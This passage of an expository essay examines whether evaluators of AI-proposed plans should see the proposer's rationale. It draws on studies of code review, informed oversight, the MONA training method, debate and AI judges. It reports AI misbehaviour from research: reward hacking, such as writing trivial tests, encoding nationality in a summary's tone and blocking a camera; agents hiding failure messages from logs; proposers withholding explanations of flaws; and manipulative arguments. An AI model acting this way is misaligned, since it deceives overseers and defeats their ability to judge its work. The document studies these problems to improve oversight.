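Suppose instead that the evaluator sees only the actions and can think of ten conditions, any of which might be the one the plan depends on. Perhaps the new backup has to be complete, or the disk needs enough free space, or nobody else can be using the database that night. Each check subtracts 1 point. Checking all ten subtracts 10, more than the 7 the answer is worth, so the evaluator does better to reject the plan without checking any of them.

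The evaluator can save a little effort by stopping as soon as a check fails. Suppose the nine irrelevant conditions all hold. If the plan is sound, the evaluator has to make all ten checks, and if it is unsound, the evaluator finds the failure after 5.5 checks on average. The expected number of checks is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 8.65, which is still more than the search is worth. The search is worthwhile only if there are eight candidates or fewer. A rationale could also help without naming the exact condition. If it narrowed the ten candidates to three, the search would take 2.7 checks on average and leave a net gain of 4.3.

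When 90% of plans are sound, an evaluator who doesn't know the answer does best by approving everything, and knowing the answer adds only 4 points. Searching through ten conditions is even less worthwhile, so the evaluator approves without checking. A search that takes a lot of effort can therefore lead to careless approvals as well as refusals.

### Recovering the reasons for a design

Software engineers often have to work out the reasons for a design after its architects have left. *Architecture Decisions* (van Heesch, 2012) describes an experiment in which 33 engineers from universities and industry attempted this. Each received a five-page description of JBoss, an open-source server program, and had to identify the design decisions behind it. For each decision, they recorded the problem it solved, the arguments for it, the requirements it met and any alternatives they could identify.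 About half also received a catalogue of architectural patterns (standard solutions to common design problems) and instructions to look for them.

Participants had at most about two hours for the task, because the three-hour session included a half-hour introduction and a half-hour break. They recovered about six decisions each, which works out to at most about 20 minutes per decision. Two outside experts then rated each decision's documentation from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very high). The average was 2.19 for participants who relied on experience and intuition and 2.61 for those who had the catalogue (p = 0.001). The catalogue made no significant difference to the number of decisions recovered.

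Up to two hours of an engineer's time therefore produced about six explanations, rated on average below the middle of the scale. The experts also rated the explanations by their own judgement, without comparing them with the actual reasons of JBoss's architects, so an explanation could be good enough to earn a high rating without being true.

The catalogue probably helped because it lists the usual reasons for using each pattern, and anyone who recognises the pattern can reuse those reasons. Similarly, an engineer reading the migration plan could guess why the software writes to both tables before the copying starts, since this is a common technique, but not that the proposer had rejected a simpler plan after a three-hour trial run. In a separate survey of practising architects, van Heesch found that budgets, deadlines and politics influenced designs alongside the technical requirements.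 Van Heesch notes that decisions made for such reasons may seem irrational to people who don't know the reasons.

People who lack the reasons may not try to rebuild them. The students who took over the hospital designs without a rationale made more mistakes but spent no extra time, so a study that measured only time would have found no disadvantage.

### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Many programmers now review proposals from AI systems every day. A coding agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program with a description, and a reviewer decides whether to merge it. The reviewer can read and run the finished code, unlike someone judging a plan that nobody has carried out.

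Research on ordinary code review, summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), suggests that reviewers need to know the reasons for a change, what it depends on, how it should behave and how it fits the surrounding code. Missing information can cause confusion and delay and make reviews harder. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), programmers often complain that AI-written code comes without a design rationale and that there is nobody to ask. One said it is harder to review because "you're reconstructing intent". This takes time, and reviewers who can't recover the intent have no standard for judging whether the code is correct. The programmers' complaints are opinions rather than measurements.

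Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

| What reviewers reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Usually block a change if they cannot resolve an uncertainty in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
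| Pause the review if it is unclear who is responsible for the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers of AI-written code were thus more likely to report reconstructing the reasoning and refusing changes. They were also more likely to check difficult logic by rewriting part of it themselves. The 43.9% is the share of reviewers, not the share of AI-written changes they block. The survey also does not separate missing reasons from other doubts about AI-written code, such as whether anyone will maintain it.

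Reviewers may also behave differently from how they say they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect. But the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, which suggests that people don't reliably reject what they find hard to follow.

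Records of real reviews show a modest increase in work. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. However, many AI-written changes seem to get no review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 of them in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61%. AI agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest. Some maintainers may have inspected changes without leaving a comment, but we would expect figures like these if many maintainers thought careful review wasn't worth the effort.

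### Do better descriptions make review cheaper?

Two studies examined the descriptions of AI-written pull requests from the same collection. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared five coding agents and found that more structured descriptions were associated with faster reviews. OpenAI Codex used headings and lists most often. Projects merged 82.6% of its pull requests, and the median time from submission to final decision was 0.02 hours, just over a minute. For GitHub Copilot, the figures were 43.0% and 13 hours. But Codex also tended to make smaller changes, and a minute leaves little time to read any description. Watanabe and colleagues warn that simpler changes or better code could explain the association.

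The other study, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026), scored 23,247 pull requests on whether the description was long enough for the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the task. It classed 406 of the descriptions (1.7%) as highly inconsistent with the code. Projects accepted 28.3% of these pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others, and took an average of 55.8 hours to merge those they accepted, compared with 16.0 hours.

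These numbers may overstate the effect of a bad rationale, because much of the gap in acceptance rates comes from one agent. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Recalculating from the published figures without Copilot gives acceptance rates of about 62% for inconsistent pull requests and 82% for the rest. The gap remained significant when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Some of the rejections were probably correct, though. In a hand-checked sample of mismatched pull requests, the most common fault was that the description claimed changes the agent had not made, and others had only placeholder text. The hours are also elapsed time, and nobody knows how much of it reviewers spent working.

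Neither study randomly assigned some reviewers to work without the description, so neither can show how much a good description saves. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) varied how much an AI review tool explained its advice to 34 participants. Participants trusted the tool more when it explained more, but the experiment did not test whether the added explanation helped them catch bad advice.

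Extra material also takes time to read. In 2024, Meta ran a randomised trial of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took longer when more suggestions were displayed, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. In the next trial, Meta collapsed the suggestions so that reviewers could open them if they wished. A designer could present a long rationale in the same way, showing the assumptions the plan depends on and collapsing the rest.

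### Can the evaluator simply say no?

If reconstructing the reasoning takes too much work, the evaluator could reject any plan it doesn't understand. In an online discussion of the informed oversight problem, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose reasons it couldn't see. The agent would then do no better than its overseer, but Christiano already planned to make overseers more capable by giving them copies of the AI as assistants. If that didn't work, Dai suggested, the agent could explain each action and the overseer could treat the explanation as a hint.

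Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are hard to discover, so an overseer that insists on understanding those reasons would never allow the actions. More capable assistants might eventually work out the reasons, but by then the agent would have thought of more sophisticated actions whose reasons were even harder to discover. In an interview, he gave the example of an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator in a certain way and justifies it with a physics argument that people can't follow. Anyone who always rejects such proposals permanently gives up a large share of what the AI could do.

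Christiano had two objections to relying on hints. First, an overseer sometimes needs hints about why an action is bad. A second AI could supply these by arguing against the action, but he thought it was an open question whether such debates would work. Second, an agent may know something only because it has absorbed complicated patterns from its training data, and it may have no short explanation to give, much as an experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill without being able to say why.

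Dai wondered why the overseer couldn't just observe that an action works. The agent's explanation could then be "X is empirically good, look for yourself". Christiano answered that an overseer who accepts this still has the original problem, because the agent may know why the action only appears to have worked. He also doubted that anyone could clearly identify which actions they understand, since every action has many consequences they understand and many they don't.

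Dai then proposed a different test, in which the overseer asks how much it would approve of the action if the idea had been its own. The overseer would sometimes approve actions with bad consequences it had not foreseen, but it would make the same mistakes acting alone. Christiano thought that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work. But he acknowledged that people often expect something to work because similar things have worked before, and that this kind of reasoning is too important to leave out.

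Dai took up this point with an example. Suppose someone tries various ways of protecting a network, and one of them happens to stop the alarm from detecting attacks. The alarm stays quiet, so they keep using that method. They have made the mistake that Christiano feared an AI would lead them into, even though nobody deceived them. This is a good argument against holding an AI's plans to a standard of understanding that people's own plans don't meet. It is weaker if the AI is searching for plans that look good, because the search will find misleading ones far more often than chance would.

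Christiano's main objection to Dai's original rule was that it would make the AI less useful than its competitors, which would put pressure on developers to drop the rule. A developer who can accept a less useful AI can still reject plans that come without their reasoning. Neither Christiano nor Dai suggested that the overseer would be better off without the explanation. Christiano complained that hints would not be enough.

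### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a training method close to Dai's rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to stop agents from learning strategies that earn a high reward over several steps in ways their designers would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards.

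It can therefore learn to take an early step that makes sense only because of a later payoff, even if no human understands the connection. An agent trained with their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, instead maximises

reward now + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that a bad program could pass them. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

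In another, the model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. It praised a Welsh teacher's finances, but questioned the same finances when the researchers changed her nationality to English. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

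The third was a simple simulated world in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct a camera with one block so they could collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA agents scored lower on the reward that ordinary training maximises, but most of the difference came from cheating by the ordinarily trained agents. None of the three tests contained a good strategy that the overseer could not understand, so they don't measure the loss that worried Christiano. Farquhar and colleagues instead illustrate that loss with an example from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would have had no reason to approve that one, and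 the researchers think MONA would be unlikely to learn it.

In the simulated world, the MONA agent did the intended task less reliably when the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates. An agent could make up for a bad overseer by planning further ahead, but planning too far ahead brought back the camera trick. A rationale could reduce this loss of reliability if it made the overseer's predictions more accurate, though the researchers did not test that. They say an agent could explain its action before the overseer rates it, but warn that this may encourage the agent to win approval for a single bad step.

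Another result from the loan task bears on Dai's suggestion that the overseer could look for itself. The researchers tried basing approval on results by having a fixed copy of a model make the loan decision from each summary, and rewarding the summary if the decision was right. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the fixed model responded to that tone. As Christiano had feared, approving whatever worked brought back the behaviour the overseer was supposed to prevent.

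Rejecting unexplained plans may still reduce performance less than Dai's original question implies. Farquhar and colleagues point out that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so an overseer can approve plans it would never have thought of. An agent trained this way could outperform its overseer by a wide margin. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for much more capable systems than those of early 2025. They did not recommend it for systems available then, which they considered too weak to justify the loss of performance.

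### Arguments that reviewers cannot rebuild

A rationale helps only evaluators who can follow it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make their successors safe. People would review the results and decide whether to release the next system. The researchers warn that humans may be unable to follow some of the agents' arguments, which might use concepts that nobody has developed or depend on rules of thumb that an AI learned from vast amounts of data. Such rules of thumb closely resemble the knowledge that Christiano thought an agent could not put into hints.

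In that situation, a reviewer could not rebuild the argument from the conclusion or find its errors by reading the full rationale. This is a prediction about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors in today's AI-generated research are still fairly easy to catch. But they also expect the volume of research to grow, which would leave reviewers less time for each result even when they could follow the reasoning.

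Splitting an argument into smaller claims might let a reviewer check parts of it, although some claims would still require difficult judgements. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check more easily. To score the new studies, a separate agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from them alone. That would test how much information the studies preserved, but not whether the original conclusions were right.

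The remaining option is for reviewers to reject every argument they can't follow. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between failing to find a way to make the next system safe, which the developers would know about, and accepting a convincing argument that is wrong. Rejecting these arguments will lead to more failures of the first kind and fewer of the second. In most fields, that would be too cautious, because later experiments would expose a bad argument. Here, the developers might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

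## Does a rationale still help when it may be wrong or misleading?

The best reason to hide a proposer's rationale is that reviewers who reject every argument they can't follow may still accept a wrong argument that they can follow. A proposer that gains from approval can choose what to say and what to leave out, so Blackwell's guarantee that more information never hurts an ideal evaluator on average doesn't settle whether reviewers should see the rationale.

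### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that how much such a message can convey depends on how closely the sender's interests match the receiver's.

Suppose a proposer knows how many days of testing a plan needs, and an evaluator decides how many to allow. Any number from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The evaluator wants to allow exactly what the plan needs, but the proposer always wants one day more. If the evaluator believed the proposer's figures, the proposer would add a day to each, so the evaluator can't trust exact figures.

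The proposer can still credibly say whether the plan needs more or less than three days. The evaluator then allows 6.5 days for "more" or 1.5 days for "less", the middle of each range. If the plan needs exactly three days, the proposer wants four, and both allowances are 2.5 days away from that, so it gains nothing by lying. If the proposer wanted more than 2.5 extra days, the evaluator would learn nothing even from this rough message.

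A rationale can be even harder to use when the proposer wants every plan approved, good or bad. Such a proposer will make whatever claim wins approval, so the evaluator can't use the claim to tell good plans from bad ones. In the backup example, the evaluator would learn nothing from the bare statement that someone has verified the new backup. An evaluator that understood this would decide as if it hadn't read the statement, and so would lose nothing by reading it, but one that believed the statement would approve every plan.

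The theory covers only claims that the evaluator can't check. If the proposer also says where to find the test record, the evaluator can catch a false claim by checking it against the record. And if the proposer of a sound plan could always point to such a record, the evaluator can treat the failure to do so as a bad sign.

### What a proposer leaves out

A designer could try to get better explanations by rewarding the agent for them. Christiano suggested training an agent to maximise the overseer's evaluation of its action plus a score for how informative its explanation is to the overseer. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that these two rewards conflict when a good explanation would lower the evaluation.

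Suppose an overseer would score a plan 8 from its actions alone and adds 3 points for a good explanation. If the plan is sound, the agent gets 11 by explaining it. If the explanation would reveal a flaw that lowers the plan's score to 2, the agent gets 5 by explaining it and 8 by saying nothing. The agent therefore explains the sound plan but not the flawed one, for which the overseer most needs an explanation. A larger reward for explanations could change this, but the agent might then favor plans that are easy to explain over plans that are good.

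Saunders suggests that the overseer score each action before reading its explanation, while remembering all earlier explanations. An explanation earns a reward only if it adds something new. An agent whose flawed plan looks good therefore does best by revealing the flaw. It might get 8 for the plan, which is scored before the flaw is revealed, and another 3 for the explanation. If the agent tries the same trick again, the overseer recognises it and gives both the plan and the explanation low scores.

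Saunders says the scheme would make training harder because each kind of explanation earns a reward only once, and an agent may learn a trick some time before it learns to explain it. Saunders adds that the scheme fails for tricks whose explanations don't carry over to new cases. It is also meant for rewarding agents in training, so an evaluator deciding whether to carry out a real plan would still want to read the explanation first.

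### AI judges become more lenient

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested what happens when an AI judge reads reasons that may be wrong. They showed 14 AI models images, including medical scans and charts, each with a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Of the 180 answers in the main test, 96 were wrong. Each judge saw the same answers with and without an explanation, so any change in its verdicts came from the explanation.

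| What the judge saw besides the image and question | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Answer and a plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Answer and the reasoning written with it | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Answer and a deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers. On average, their ability to tell the two apart did not clearly improve or worsen. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for empty filler text.

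How much harm this does depends on how bad the consequences of mistakes are. Suppose a judge of plans behaved the same way and faced the payoffs from the backup example. If 70% of plans were sound, the judge's average payoff would fall from −1.5 without explanations to −2.3 with plain justifications. If 90% were sound, the payoff would rise from 4.6 to 5.1, because most of the extra approvals would go to sound plans.

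Telling the judge to be stricter might offset the leniency. Cai and colleagues tested this on ten of the judges, using persuasive explanations. Telling the judges to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by a quarter on average, but the effect varied widely. One judge rejected 22.7 percentage points more of the wrong answers, and another rejected one point fewer.

Removing persuasive language probably wouldn't help these judges much. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, and those that read as more rhetorical did not mislead the judges more. The judgments depended on whether the text supported the particular answer. An explanation borrowed from another question made all 14 judges more likely to reject the answer. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly found that one-sided arguments steer models' answers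 to controversial questions, and that the content of the arguments explains the change.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more of the wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna became more lenient in a separate test. Every judge also saw the image, which contained the evidence needed to answer, so an explanation could direct the judge's attention but add few facts. The results therefore measure the danger of a rationale when it can add little information, whereas a plan's rationale may contain facts the evaluator cannot find elsewhere.

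### One side's argument, or both

Another way to deal with a misleading argument is to let someone argue against it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method for this in 2018, called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Consultancy is closer to the case of an AI defending its own plan.

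*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using AI judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. A consultant that chose its own answer was equally convincing whether that answer was right or wrong. When a debater chose its own answer and faced an opponent, the judges were slightly less accurate than with the consultant if the answer was right, but much more accurate if it was wrong.

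Debate compared less favourably with giving the judge no argument. On some tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. Most judges did better with debate than when they answered without the article, but they did better still when they read the article themselves. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone. These results favour giving judges the evidence itself when possible.

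A more recent experiment is closer to plan review because the judge assesses a finished proposal. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a proposer wrote an answer to a problem and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The table gives results on 976 programming problems for two different judges, with the same proposer and critic. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, and a perfect judge scores 1.

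| What the judge saw besides the problem | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Answer and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The proposer's defence added little for either judge. A single critique was as useful as a full debate. The stronger judge gained less from the critic because it was better at finding mistakes on its own. Unlike a critic, a second proposer with its own answer and defence did not help. Adding one made no significant difference in one pair of models and lowered the score in another.

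Debate improved on consultancy in three of the five combinations of models that Elasky and colleagues tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often repeated the critic's opinion without checking it. Adding a critic can therefore make a judge do less checking of its own. One of these judges had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

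Telling a judge to be suspicious can also backfire. The original instructions warned the judge that the proposer's defence was biased and required it to work through its own example. Removing these and two other instructions raised the weaker judge's score with the defence from 0.692 to 0.774. In some of the full debates, the judge had overruled a correct answer that both sides supported, using its own invented counterexamples, which often contained arithmetic mistakes. The simpler instructions also halved debate's advantage over consultancy for this judge, from about 14 percentage points to seven.

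### People who read the arguments

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI assistant whose initial answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other participants and 75% for the AI alone. The arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved.

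However, people who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs confirmation. Everyone could also question the AI, so nobody judged its answer blind. If the result holds, arguments on both sides may be most useful when a proposer is usually right and its evaluators are used to agreeing with it.

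Having an opposing debater doesn't remove the effect of manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters accuse different suspects in detective stories, using only facts from the story. In most debates, the researchers changed one side's speeches to make them wordier, add jargon or logical fallacies, or exploit anchoring. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose who they thought was the culprit. The changes shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person.

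None of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own, but all four estimated effects were in the same direction. The researchers had also kept only the debate versions that swayed at least one AI judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it. A proposer that had not tested its wording on a judge might have less success, but training a proposer for approval would in effect test its wording many times.

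People may find false arguments hardest to resist when they know little about the subject. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with low confidence in their own answer. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence offers little protection. An evaluator who lacks the facts behind a plan has good reason to want a rationale, but is also less able to tell when it is false.

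### Explanations that readers can check

By 2023, many experiments had tested whether AI explanations improve people's decisions, and the results were confusing. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposed that an explanation helps mainly when it lets the reader check the answer. Fok and Weld judged explanations by whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone.

Their main example is an AI that says whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to believe the AI or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws its path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This can help even when the AI is less accurate than the person. However, the check can only confirm that there is a way out, because a path that crosses a wall does not show that there is none.

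The same drawing may be useless for another question. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI says which is closest. A path to that exit doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, a plan alone doesn't show that it is the cheapest available.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people check the AI's answer, usually because it listed the factors that had influenced the AI. In 21 of those 24, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three, they did better, but they also did so without the explanation. In the remaining five comparisons, people could check the answer, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

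The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five cases, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable. One of the five comes from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people questioned an AI. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed another part of that experiment, on general-knowledge questions, and found that people who talked to the AI for longer were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have succeeded mostly by answering what they already knew and accepting the AI's answer for the rest, with little checking. Fok and Weld cite the part about long texts, so the reanalysis weakens their case but doesn't overturn it.

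Later experiments with AI judges partly support the theory. In Elasky and colleagues' programming tests, critics helped when they gave the judge something specific to try, such as an input that would make the program fail, and the judge tried it. But the results also show that a judge might not check.

Cai and colleagues found this even in a separate set of easy questions, 93% of which the judges could answer correctly on their own. A persuasive explanation lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. In another test, the researchers drew a red box around the object that the answer named, which showed the judges where to look. The judges rejected 73% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation, and 50.3% with both the plain explanation and the box. They seem to have treated the box as further support instead of using it to check the claim.

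An explanation can help an evaluator check an answer even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached it. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an accurate account of the AI's reasoning matters less than whether the reader can check the answer. A proposer could find a plan by intuition and justify it afterwards with a calculation, and the evaluator could still rely on the calculation if it is right. A rationale that may not match the proposer's real reasoning is therefore less worrying, as long as the evaluator relies only on the parts it has checked.

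### Actions can be chosen to look good

Even when its rationale is hidden, the proposer can influence the evaluator by choosing actions that look good. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this problem for AI systems that learn from the ratings of people who see only part of what happened. In their analysis, a person overestimates the agent's behaviour if the value they would expect from what they saw is higher than its true value, and underestimates it if that value is lower.

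Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with an agent whose behaviour is truly the best:

- Deceptive inflation means that people overestimate the agent more on average, and that its behaviour appears better.
- Overjustification means that people underestimate the agent less on average, but its behaviour is truly worse.

In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software while a person reads the log. If an installation fails, the agent can keep the error messages out of the log. When the log shows nothing about an installation, the person can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the person too rarely suspects the agent of hiding failures, the agent earns better ratings by hiding them.

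Overjustification can look like conscientiousness. An agent that has installed something successfully may fill the log with details the user doesn't want, because the user might otherwise think it skipped the job. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes, but spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

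They prove that an agent which earns the best possible ratings must show at least one of these failures if its behaviour isn't truly the best and the truly best agent wouldn't earn the best ratings. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. It rests on a simple equation for averages:

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation.

Suppose the shop's seven-step migration plan is worth 10, but an evaluator who can't see why it is so complicated rates it 6. Closing the shop and copying everything at once is worth 7 because of the lost sales, and the evaluator rates it 7 because it is easy to understand. A proposer that maximizes its rating will choose to close the shop. The left side of the equation then rises from −4 to 0, so either overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen. Here, underestimation has fallen from 4 to 0 while the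 true value has dropped by 3, which is overjustification. The robot routes that looked sensible on an outdated map but had much higher costs fit the same definition.

In this case, a short rationale explaining why the better plan was complicated would have prevented the loss. But a rationale can also add to deceptive inflation, since a proposer can lie about what it has done. Lang and colleagues do not model this, although they mention that an AI could falsely tell its owner that their investments are growing. Their theorem therefore shows that blind review would not end manipulation, but it does not show whether informed review would increase or reduce it.

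The result also applies to proposers that learn from approval, and a model that never learns from approval has less reason to please the evaluator. In the installation example, the person sees the log but not the commands. An evaluator who read the commands would notice the one that hides the errors. Showing the actions therefore removes some opportunities for deception. The remaining ones depend on facts that the actions don't reveal, such as whether a safety check in the plan could ever fail.

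### Which parts are worth the risk?

The safest part of a rationale to show is a claim the evaluator can test, along with whatever it needs to run the test. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes how to build a review around such claims. A person decides whether to accept a single model's answer based only on the checks it passes, and each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most 20% and the checks err independently, a false claim passes three checks less than 1% of the time, however well the model argues.

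Evaluators need to treat evidence with more care than a complete witness, because a proposer can choose which true facts to present. An evaluator given the shop's 30-day log, for instance, should be able to ask for a longer one, and should treat the proposer's list of assumptions as a starting point.

The purposes of steps and the rejected alternatives are riskier to show, because they are partly arguments for the plan. They are still worth showing when the evaluator can test them. If the proposer says it rejected a simpler plan because a trial run took three hours, the evaluator can ask for the record of that run, but there is no such record to ask for if the proposer says only that the simpler plan felt less reliable.

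General argument for approving the plan is the part of a rationale with the weakest case for being shown to evaluators. The proposer's defence raised the weaker programming judge's score by only 0.03 and the stronger one's by less than 0.01, while explanations made the image judges accept more wrong answers. Even plain justifications had this effect, so a designer would have to remove the argument for the conclusion as well as the persuasive wording. A separate critic could read the full rationale and pass on only specific objections and facts to check. Other tests give some support to this kind of selection. Filtering an agent's reasoning sometimes helped AI monitors more than showing all of it, and hiding all of it was never the best option.

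## Which properties of a plan can be judged blind?

An evaluator can see that a plan goes over budget without knowing the proposer's reasons. But it can't tell from a list of steps whether the proposer searched 30 days of logs or a whole year. Designers who want to hide as much of a rationale as possible need a way to tell in advance which properties can be judged without it.

An evaluator can judge a property blind only if cases that look the same to it always match in that property, and only if it has the resources to check.

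### Cases that look the same

Mahran's theory of evaluation in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes the first of these conditions precise. An evaluator divides all the cases it might meet into groups whose members it can't tell apart. Mahran calls each group a cell, and the cells together a partition. Two cases s and s′ are in the same cell when P(s) = P(s′), where P(s) is what the evaluator perceives in case s.

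The evaluator bases its verdict on what it perceives, so the verdict is g(P(s)) for some function g. If P(s) = P(s′), then g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)), so the evaluator must give both cases the same verdict, whatever g is. Mahran is mainly interested in whether tests can show that an AI model lacks an ability, but this step of the argument applies to any kind of review.

In plan review, a case is a plan and the situation in which someone would carry it out. Suppose the backup example has two possible plans. Someone has tested the old backup, but may not have tested the new one.

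| Case | Plan | New backup | Deletes a backup? | Leaves a tested backup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete the old backup, then migrate | Tested | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Delete the old backup, then migrate | Untested | Yes | No |
| 3 | Keep the old backup and migrate | Tested | No | Yes |
| 4 | Keep the old backup and migrate | Untested | No | Yes |

A blind evaluator sees only the plan, so it can't tell case 1 from case 2, or case 3 from case 4. It can judge whether a plan deletes the old backup, because the answer is the same within each pair. It can't judge whether a plan that deletes the old backup leaves a tested one. If it approves such plans, it is wrong in case 2, and if it rejects them, it is wrong in case 1. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the odds of approval are the same in both cases. However, every plan that keeps the old backup leaves a tested one, so the evaluator can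 approve those plans on this point without asking anything.

Adding more evaluators who see only the plan doesn't help either. Mahran proves that a new observer lets a group tell more cases apart only if that observer separates two cases that all the existing observers confuse. For instance, someone who reads the test records can separate cases 1 and 3 from cases 2 and 4. The records alone don't separate case 1 from case 3, but together with the plan they separate all four.

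An unsupported statement from the proposer doesn't distinguish case 1 from case 2 as the records do, because the proposer can write the same thing in both. Mahran considers an evaluator that checks several sources of information against one another, where a model controls one of them. The model can then mislead the evaluator only about cases that none of the other sources can distinguish. Asking the model to explain itself in text it already controls adds no independent source, but a log it can't edit does.

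A blind evaluator can't find these blind spots by examining its own experience, because cases 1 and 2 look the same to it. The designer has to look for them by trying to imagine two situations in which the same actions would deserve different verdicts. One such pair shows that the property fails the test, but the property may still fail if the designer can't think of one.

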